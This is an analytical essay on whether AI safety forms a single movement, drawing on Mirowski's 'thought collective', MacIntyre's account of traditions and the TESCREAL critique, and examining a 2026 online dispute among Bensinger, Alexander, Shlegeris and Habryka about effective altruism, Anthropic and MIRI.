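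The economist Friedrich Hayek and fewer than 40 others formed the Mont Pelerin Society in Switzerland in 1947. Mirowski and Plehwe, in *The road from Mont Pèlerin*, call it a "thought collective", an idea from the history of science. Members of such a group criticise and rework one another's ideas over generations, and no single thinker lays down the doctrine. They may innovate in small ways, but the others will exclude anyone who strays too far. For the society's first two decades, Hayek alone decided who could join. Later, two members had to approach a candidate, who then had to pass a vetting.

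Members and their allies built several layers of institutions around the society. They came to dominate some university departments, such as economics at Chicago, and had the support of sympathetic foundations. One of these, the Volker Fund, kept a directory of like-minded intellectuals that had 1,841 names by 1956. Think tanks then carried the ideas to politicians and the public. In 1981 the British businessman Antony Fisher founded an organisation to help start more think tanks, and by 2014 it listed 495 affiliates in 96 countries.

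The members had real disagreements, including one over mathematical economics. Economists at Chicago tried to combine neoliberalism with this approach, which most of their profession used, but Hayek thought it could not explain how markets work. Plehwe and Schmelzer (2015), in *Marketing Marketization*, call neoliberalism "plural" because the society included the Chicago, Austrian and Freiburg schools as well as American libertarians. They still find common norms in it. In its 1947 statement of aims, the society claimed that markets were superior to state direction, but it also wanted a state that would protect property and could set minimum standards compatible with the market.

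Mirowski says that loyalty to certain core ideas, more than money or institutions, held the neoliberals together, and that the institutions existed mainly to spread those ideas. He needs the ideas to distinguish neoliberals from their allies. By his own account, American think tanks from the 1970s promoted an alliance of neoliberals with evangelicals, neoconservatives, white supremacists and others. If sharing think tanks were enough to make a group neoliberal, all of these allies would be neoliberals, and Mirowski insists that they were not.

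Mirowski is less careful when he classifies individuals. He declares the science writer Matt Ridley a member in good standing, largely because Ridley had been a research associate at one neoliberal think tank and won a prize from another. These ties show that neoliberals liked Ridley's work, but not which of their ideas he accepted. Mirowski also treats the members' rejection of the word "neoliberal" as concealment. That may be true of some of them, since Hayek's circle did use the word early on, but if denying the label counts as evidence of membership, nobody can show that they don't belong. Critics who suspect Amodei of being a secret effective altruist should be wary of this reasoning.

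AI safety has some of the same layers. Open Philanthropy plays the Volker Fund's role with much more money, and the field has its own forums, conferences and research institutes. But it has never had anyone in Hayek's position, who could have kept Amodei out in 2021 or could expel Yudkowsky now. A critic who applied Mirowski's method strictly would probably find a smaller collective around Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, with MIRI at its edge. The more closely a group resembled the Mont Pelerin Society, with members and a statement of aims, the more the charge would be against an organisation rather than a field.

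### MacIntyre on traditions

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought disagreement was part of what makes a tradition, whereas Losurdo and Mirowski both treat it as a problem to explain away. Early (2001) explains in *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* that MacIntyre defines a tradition as an argument extended through time, in which people define and redefine certain fundamental agreements. They do so partly through conflict with outsiders who reject those agreements, and partly through debates among themselves about what the agreements mean and why they matter.

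MacIntyre's examples are ordinary institutions. In a passage from *After Virtue* quoted in Waggish's *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition*, he writes that a university's common life consists partly of a continuous argument about what a university is and ought to be. He adds that living traditions "embody continuities of conflict". If the professors stopped arguing, it would be a sign that the tradition was dying rather than united.

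On this view, the divisions within AI safety could be evidence that it is a single tradition, depending on what the factions are arguing about. When Soares says that anyone who builds superintelligence must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require building it, he is telling lab leaders what follows from a danger that he and they both acknowledge, so their debate takes place inside the tradition. When Sacks calls the same people a "Doomer Industrial Complex", he is outside the tradition because he rejects the agreement they start from.

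Applying the same test to Haiti would lead to a different conclusion from Losurdo's. Losurdo says that Louverture read the French Declaration of the Rights of Man, which had not originally covered black people in the colonies, and claimed its rights for them. Louverture and the liberals who wanted to keep slavery were arguing over what the same text meant, so MacIntyre would have good reason to place both in one tradition, even though they fought a war over it.

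Traditions can fail by MacIntyre's standard, so his account does not let every movement turn its quarrels into a virtue. Early describes three stages in a tradition's development. At first people do not systematically question its authoritative texts. Then they discover that the texts conflict, or that the tradition cannot deal with some problem. Finally, they revise their beliefs to overcome the difficulty. Sometimes they cannot do this with the resources they have. Their methods stop settling debates, and rival answers to the main questions multiply. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis.

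To get out of an epistemological crisis, members of a tradition need new ideas that solve the problem, explain why the tradition could not solve it before, and keep some continuity with their earlier beliefs. If nobody finds such ideas, the tradition has failed by its own standards. A critic who accepts Fraser's point that only agents have to be coherent can therefore still use MacIntyre to judge AI safety by its own standards. The critic can ask whether the field can still learn, without treating it as a person who holds two opinions.

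People in the field are still having Legg's 2011 argument about whether safety research can come before attempts to build AI. But by 2023 Tallinn had decided that investing in careful labs had not worked, and his reasons come close to meeting MacIntyre's conditions. He could explain why the plan had once seemed sensible, why it failed and what governments should do instead, and he still wanted to prevent the same catastrophe. He did not persuade the labs, however, and a tradition may still be in crisis if some of its members learn this lesson and others learn the opposite.

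### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group AI safety with a much larger set of movements, which they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and extropians were an especially optimistic group of transhumanists in the 1990s. Singularitarians want to create machines that surpass people, and cosmists hope that minds will spread through space.

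In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) rests on values from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

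Shared descent is only one of the critics' grounds for grouping the seven ideologies together. They also call them "interconnected and overlapping", as quoted on Kris Yotam's wiki, and it is easy to find people who belonged to several. Bostrom helped to found a transhumanist association before he became a leading longtermist, and Yudkowsky was a singularitarian before he inspired the rationalists. The third ground is a shared hope that technology will bring people, or their digital successors, to a utopia in space.

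The objection is that the bundle joins people who oppose one another. It groups Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down, with people who want to build AGI as soon as possible. It also includes effective altruists who donate to fight malaria and have no interest in the singularity. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and his co-author Eli Sennesh complained in 2023 that the acronym lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets.

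Torres replied to the point about AI in a 2023 essay on effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible. Torres describes the dispute between accelerationists and the people they call doomers as a family quarrel, because both want the same cosmic future and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone on the way. Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on AGI and instead build systems for well-defined tasks, which they could test for safety. In their view, a dispute about how carefully to build AGI leaves out the most important option, which is not to build it.

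This reply is enough for an external critic who thinks the cosmic future is a bad goal. But it does not help anyone who wants to charge AI safety with contradiction, because related groups that share a goal can disagree about how to reach it without betraying it. The reply also does not address the effective altruists who never wanted that future.

A field's origins are an unreliable guide to what its members believe now. Chemistry grew partly out of alchemy, but chemists no longer aim to make gold. To show that attitudes from eugenics survive in AI safety, critics have to find them in what people in the field say and do today. The history can then help explain how those attitudes got there.

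A hostile name can fit a group even if, as with "TESCREALists", few people would use it for themselves. Mirowski points out that German opponents of the Austrian School of economics gave it that name as an insult, and that Thorstein Veblen coined "neoclassical" for a kind of economics he did not practise. Both names lasted because they described something real. A critic who invents a label still has to show that the people under it are connected by institutions, descent or a shared argument.

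### Which test makes AI safety a unit

The tests draw different boundaries. The table applies them to three people and one movement. It assumes the field's fundamental agreement is that AI could cause human extinction and that preventing this should be a priority.

| | Common institutions | Common descent | Common argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes |
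| Geoffrey Hinton | Barely | No | Yes |
| Effective accelerationists | No | Yes, according to Torres | No |

Hinton spent his career on neural networks, at universities and at Google, and began to warn publicly about extinction only in 2023. A test that excludes him from AI safety because he was never a transhumanist, but includes people who mock the idea of AI risk, identifies the wrong group. Shared institutions are a better test, but institutional ties are strong between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic and weak almost everywhere else.

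A shared argument is the best way to define AI safety as a field. This definition includes both the people who want careful labs and the people who want no labs at all, and it explains why they keep answering one another. Soares, Mowshowitz and Lifland all wrote detailed criticisms of Amodei in the autumn of 2026, and they would hardly have done so if they thought his understanding of safety had nothing to do with theirs.

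This test makes the critic's charge harder to prove, though. If a shared argument unites AI safety, its members are bound to hold conflicting positions, so the conflict itself cannot be the fault. The critic would have to show that the argument no longer makes progress, or that some participants do not act on the positions they defend.

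## A 2026 dispute over who "they" are

In April 2026, people inside AI safety made the charge against one another and then argued about whom it covered. Someone had asked Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, what bad things effective altruists had done about AI risk. He answered on X that they had been a major early source of money and staff for two of the leading AI companies. He also blamed "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" for spreading three harmful attitudes. Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue and that MIRI itself had helped start the AI race. Buck Shlegeris then told both of them that they had grouped together people who believed different things.

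Shlegeris has worked in more than one faction. He runs Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, and used to work at MIRI, according to Redwood's staff profile *Buck Shlegeris*. He also talks regularly to many of the people Bensinger seemed to be criticising, so he knew their views better than Bensinger did but was probably more inclined to defend them.

### Three attitudes and who holds them

Bensinger described the first attitude as the view that AI will soon be vastly superhuman, but that good scientists should worry only about dangers they can already see. The second is a double standard about proof, in which developers may assume they can make AI safe until someone proves otherwise, but everyone should assume governments cannot cooperate until someone proves they can. The third is that people who fear AI should coordinate to play down their fears so they have influence when they need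 it.

Shlegeris went through the attitudes one by one. He distinguished Anthropic's leaders from the people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy around 2022, such as Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith.

| Attitude | Anthropic's leaders | Open Philanthropy's former AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Worry only about dangers already visible | Fits, in a simple form | Does not fit |
| Demand proof from critics of AI development and from supporters of a treaty | Somewhat fair | Does not fit |
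| Coordinate to play down fears | Mostly does not fit | Does not fit |

He said that the former staff had spent years trying to think through the dangers of superintelligence in detail and had never pressed him to hide his worries. The third attitude did not fit Anthropic's leaders either, because they did not see themselves as coordinating with other people in AI safety.

The first attitude sounds contradictory because it combines a frightening forecast with a refusal to think about what the forecast implies. But Shlegeris also reported that Amodei doubts whether intelligence far above the human level would bring much extra power. If so, Amodei uses the cautious method but doesn't accept the full forecast, which came from former staff who didn't use that method. Bensinger committed the goomba fallacy by combining one group's prediction with another group's rule about evidence. Shlegeris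 thought Amodei's view indefensible, but a bad forecast wouldn't mean that Amodei had contradicted himself.

Bensinger apologised for much of this. He had mixed up the present views of Amodei and some other leading figures with widespread tendencies. He suspected those tendencies went back to choices the leaders of effective altruism had made years earlier. He had also deliberately included his criticisms in his summaries, so nobody would have recognised the three attitudes as their own.

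Bensinger's apology separates a charge about leaders' present views from a charge about a widespread tendency. A critic can check a leader's views by reading what the leader says, but a widespread tendency belongs to a shared practice, so the critic has to show how people pass it on. Bensinger was unsure how to divide responsibility for the tendencies among the people around Open Philanthropy, the movement's Oxford wing and MIRI. He allowed that some of the tendencies might have developed against the leaders' wishes.

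Bensinger did not withdraw the claim about money and staff. He still called Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster, and said that much of the extinction-focused part of effective altruism worked as a talent pipeline for Anthropic. Alexander did not deny that safety-minded people had helped build Anthropic, but he thought the world was better for it. This part of the charge survived, but it is a charge of doing harm, and Bensinger had said that effective altruism's overall effect on AI risk was probably positive, though he was very uncertain.

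### How loudly to warn

Alexander said he had not seen effective altruists, apart from Bankman-Fried, lie or hide their beliefs much. Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of doom at 50%. He had also said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development until developers could make a very strong case for safety. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". He wished for five to ten more years, but said that rival countries were building the same technology and that an agreement to slow down would be hard to enforce.

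The quotations show that both men had spoken publicly about the danger. But the two percentages may not refer to the same thing. Shlegeris believed Amodei put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 5%. Alexander largely accepted this and added that Amodei saw a high risk of something like permanent dictatorship.

Bensinger replied with a better version of his complaint, asking whether an uninformed person would learn how dangerous the situation was from Anthropic's average statement, weighted by how visible the company made it. Amodei gave the 25% figure because someone asked him on stage, and Anthropic had put no such warning on its front page. Amodei had spoken to lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", although he expected very powerful AI within years.

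This version is an internal critique of Anthropic. It compares what the company's leader believes with what he tells the public, so it doesn't depend on what any other effective altruist thinks. One of Shlegeris's comments counts against it, because he thought Amodei had been reasonably honest in public about the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI and simply considered that risk low. Even if Shlegeris is right, that does not explain why Amodei called long-term risks distant while expecting very powerful AI so soon. However, nobody in the exchange tried to measure the average statement. Amodei's essays that September, which warned that AI agents might take over the internet, also make it harder to bring the same charge about the following months.

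Bensinger took a second standard from engineering. He wrote that no mature branch of engineering accepts "you can't prove this is going to kill a ton of people" as an argument for building something. This is an external critique, so it would apply to Anthropic whatever its founders believed.

### The charge against MIRI

Alexander wrote that MIRI was "directly responsible for all of our current problems" because it had introduced DeepMind to its funders, drawn Musk and Altman into AI and excited Silicon Valley about superintelligence. MIRI had always warned that the technology might destroy the world, but Alexander thought investors had paid less attention to the warning. He found it odd that people with this record would criticise others for choosing their words carefully.

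MIRI is responsible for only some of this. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, but Musk's fear of AI came largely from Bostrom and his circle. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom had written a bestseller, while Yudkowsky had spread the idea through fan fiction aimed at sincere nerds. Shlegeris called Alexander's accusation "quite unfair".

Bensinger denied that MIRI had brought advanced AI closer on balance. He said the fear of doing so had constrained everything he wrote in his 13 years there. That is evidence that MIRI was careful, but only weak evidence about its effect on AI progress. He also recalled that when MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI, others insisted on supporting Altman and Musk because they considered Hassabis untrustworthy. This fits Soares's later recollection that he had been more pessimistic than his public welcome suggested. It also makes the welcome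 harder to defend, since MIRI apparently had doubts it was willing to share in private.

In any case, MIRI's record does not excuse Anthropic. Bensinger told Alexander that he could blame MIRI as much as the labs and still conclude that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly.

Alexander withdrew a different accusation, that MIRI had a communications strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had seen several of its communications staff attack them, and had assumed that anything enough of those staff said seriously was in some sense an official message. Yudkowsky told him that it was not. Bensinger states in his profile that he speaks for himself and not necessarily for his employer, although he adds that "we agree about an awful lot". Critics should respect such a disclaimer up to a point, but if everyone in a communications department makes the same attack in a personal capacity, the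 organisation benefits from it without having to answer for it.

Alexander also tried to narrow his target from "MIRI & Co" to PauseAI, Bensinger, "maybe sort of" Yudkowsky and "a slightly different co", but he could not find a word for these people that did not also cover some he liked. Even "PauseAI" is ambiguous. Habryka uses it for the American organisation, and had to defend this to someone who insisted that Pause AI US was not Pause AI. A person who knew the British branch well said that it spent essentially no time thinking about other safety advocates. Alexander's accusation was reduced to a complaint about how a few people behave online, which may be fair but is no longer about an organisation or a faction.

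### Whose views count as the movement's

Habryka thought Shlegeris had defended the wrong people, because almost none of the staff Shlegeris named still worked for the funder, let alone ran it. He thought Bensinger had exaggerated but was reasonably accurate about Anthropic's leaders, and guessed that Bensinger was also right about the heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. Habryka said these people held an enormous share of the authority over effective altruism. He thought those a level below them had more reasonable beliefs, but that these beliefs had surprisingly little influence on what became a priority.

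Grouping people by authority makes sense for predicting what a movement will do. If a foundation's staff want a treaty but its head does not, campaigners for a treaty may get no money. But the heads of three organisations can each answer only for their own, so Habryka's grouping produces three separate charges, two of which depend on guesses about what someone privately believes. Habryka also had a grievance, because the funder had stopped supporting Lightcone, a decision Shlegeris regretted too.

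Another argument for the wider grouping was the estimate that about 55% of effective altruism's safety talent worked at Anthropic. But Alexander eventually placed Amodei outside the movement, describing his worldview as consistent and "next door to our movement's", and Amodei as something between a friend and a negotiating partner. This undermines Alexander's first reply to Bensinger, which had quoted Amodei to show that effective altruists were candid. Amodei's candour is evidence of theirs only if he belongs to the movement, and in that case critics can reasonably ask the movement about Anthropic.

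On Stahl's account, whether people share norms depends on whose criticism they accept. Bensinger and Alexander both apologised when Shlegeris corrected them, so by this test the three belong to one practice. It is less clear that Anthropic's leaders belong to it. Shlegeris said they do not see themselves as coordinating with the rest of the field, and they may not think they owe it an answer.

### The portfolio defence

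Alexander also defended the field as a whole. He wrote that all the options were bad and unlikely to work, so he had no better plan than "a portfolio of all the different desperate hard strategies". In his view, most of the field was carrying this out admirably, but MIRI and a few people from PauseAI were trying to sabotage every strategy except their own. He argued that if they had got their way, Anthropic would not exist and less careful companies would be racing with hardly any alignment research. The world would have gained a couple of years, but he thought these would have been useless because people recognize the danger only as it approaches.

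If somebody chooses the bets as an investor would, AI safety's factions are parts of a single plan and the field looks like an agent. Critics can then ask why the plan favours the labs. Habryka complained that more than 200 people worried about AI had gone to work at Anthropic or tried to influence OpenAI from within, when they could have been drafting treaties and explaining the danger to politicians. A defender who accepts that the bets are coordinated can no longer object that the field is divided, because that objection treats the people who built Anthropic and the people who feared it as strangers with opposite opinions.

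If nobody chose the mix of strategies, the "portfolio" is a coincidence. It may be a lucky one, since an unplanned forest with many kinds of tree can survive a disease that would kill a plantation. But nobody can take credit for the mix, and MIRI cannot betray a plan it never joined. Shlegeris didn't think MIRI was trying to sabotage anything. He thought people at MIRI and PauseAI attacked other strategies because they sincerely, perhaps foolishly, believed that the strategies were bad or that the people behind them were corrupt.

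A middle possibility is that the factions choose their strategies separately but agree not to attack one another's, which would require a truce but no investor. Alexander seems to have had something like this in mind when he complained of feeling like "a chump trying to cooperate while you're defecting". Bensinger asked how the truce was supposed to work. By his account, Amodei had begun an essay by misrepresenting MIRI's argument and calling people who held such views "quasi-religious". Bensinger asked why that counted as cooperation when MIRI's criticism of Amodei counted as defection.

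Another commenter explained the quarrel with a bargaining game. Two players each name the percentage of a pie that they want. If the numbers total 100 or less, each gets what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. An equal split is stable because a player who asks for more leaves both with nothing, and a player who asks for less gets less. But a split of 35 and 65 is stable for the same reason. If the players also measure the pie differently, each can sincerely think that the other took too much. Alexander and Bensinger had never agreed on what each side owed the other, so "defecting" could only mean doing something the speaker considered unfair.

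Even a deliberate portfolio can fail if one bet spoils another. A PauseAI volunteer who liked the idea wanted bets that were "mostly disjunctive", meaning that any one of them could succeed without the others. Suppose that a campaign for a treaty has a 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a careful lab has a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%.

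But if the lab also halves the treaty's chance to 10%, the total falls to

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%,

which is slightly worse than the treaty campaign alone. The numbers are invented, but the two sides disagree about exactly this kind of interference. Bensinger thought Anthropic had damaged the prospects of a treaty, because Amodei had been the loudest of the lab heads in saying that there was no point in trying to coordinate with China. Alexander thought MIRI's style had put people off the whole subject, so that Amodei had to distance himself from it in order to be heard. Shlegeris replied that most of Amodei's audience had never heard of MIRI.

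A commenter who had given up on the portfolio idea worried that safety research could also do harm. A company may hold back a model because of an obvious fault, then release it once researchers fix that fault, even though the model has others that nobody has noticed. Someone else replied that companies seldom hold models back for such reasons, so fixing the obvious faults would do little harm.

### Organisations that change over time

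Some of the confusion in April was about dates. Habryka objected that the people Shlegeris cited had left the funder, but one commenter replied that many of Bensinger's complaints were about the past, when those people still worked there. Another thought it strange to treat Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving as the same entity after so many senior people had left. Habryka argued that a new chief executive's beliefs are a better guide to the atmosphere around an organisation than the founder's.

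Which leader's beliefs matter depends on the charge. A critic of the 2017 grant to OpenAI needs to know what Karnofsky believed at the time, while a critic of next year's grants needs to know what his successor believes. The organisation can still owe people an explanation for what it did under earlier managers, just as a company still owes its debts after its directors resign. But an organisation that drops an ideal under new managers has changed its mind, as Yudkowsky did, rather than contradicted itself.

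The way an organisation makes decisions can also change. A participant in *lukeprog's quick takes* suggested that people stop saying "OP is funding X" about present-day Open Philanthropy. The phrase used to mean that Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant to Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, which almost never refused. If Open Philanthropy did not recommend a grant, people could assume that most of its staff thought the money would do more good elsewhere. When a donor's preferences come to count for more, a decision not to fund something reveals less about what the staff think, and a critic has to decide whether to charge the advisers or the donor.

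A charge about what an individual said in the past can also be hard to settle, because it may rest on conversations that nobody else can check. One commenter remembered Cotra saying things some years earlier that resembled the first and third attitudes. Another asked ChatGPT to search her writings and concluded that it had found no such statements. The first commenter noticed that ChatGPT had reported "clear resonances", but was only about 75% confident that the remarks they remembered had ever been written down. They had no such complaint about Cotra now.

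Bensinger had run into the same problem before, over a short review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. Bensinger thought MacAskill believed that the labs were sensible and that things were going well. Shlegeris told him that MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%, thought this far too high and considered the companies reckless. Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident and was still partly thinking of MacAskill's earlier, less worried views. He also thought the review made it easy to misread MacAskill's position. Bensinger and MacAskill were probably both at fault, since a critic should check whether someone's views have changed, but can do so only if that person makes the change public.

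### Back to larger groups

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, widened the criticism to the whole movement, accusing it of growing too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. By then Alexander had started another dispute by publishing an essay against what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the advice that people who think their AI company is reckless should leave and warn the public.

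Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, answered Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In Buterin's summary, Alexander wanted to leave room for a "plan C", in which the good companies get as far ahead as they can and then use their lead to make AI safer. Buterin thought this amounted to the openly nationalist case for winning the race. He traced it to the "Bay Area AI intellectual scene", which he thought had moved from large coalitions to small ones. Alexander's essay alone cannot establish that claim, because it is about a practice shared by a group.

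People again complained that a writer had misdescribed his opponents. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objected that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the proposal. In Irving's stronger version, a lab stops research on more capable AI and moves the staff to alignment and products, then resumes the research if others do not follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also disagreed with Alexander, but noted that Alexander still supported a global pause and that the practical differences were smaller than they looked.

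In a later debate about racing and then stopping, Habryka said that one of the biggest problems was the question "who is 'you'?" People were discussing what would happen "if you race", but none of the participants would be at the frontier. The racing would be done by a company whose executives had made commitments to backers who mostly profit only if it keeps racing. Defenders of AI safety usually try to clear the people who feared AI of blame by distinguishing them from the people who built it. Habryka used the same distinction to warn anyone who supports a careful lab that the lab may not stop when its supporters would.
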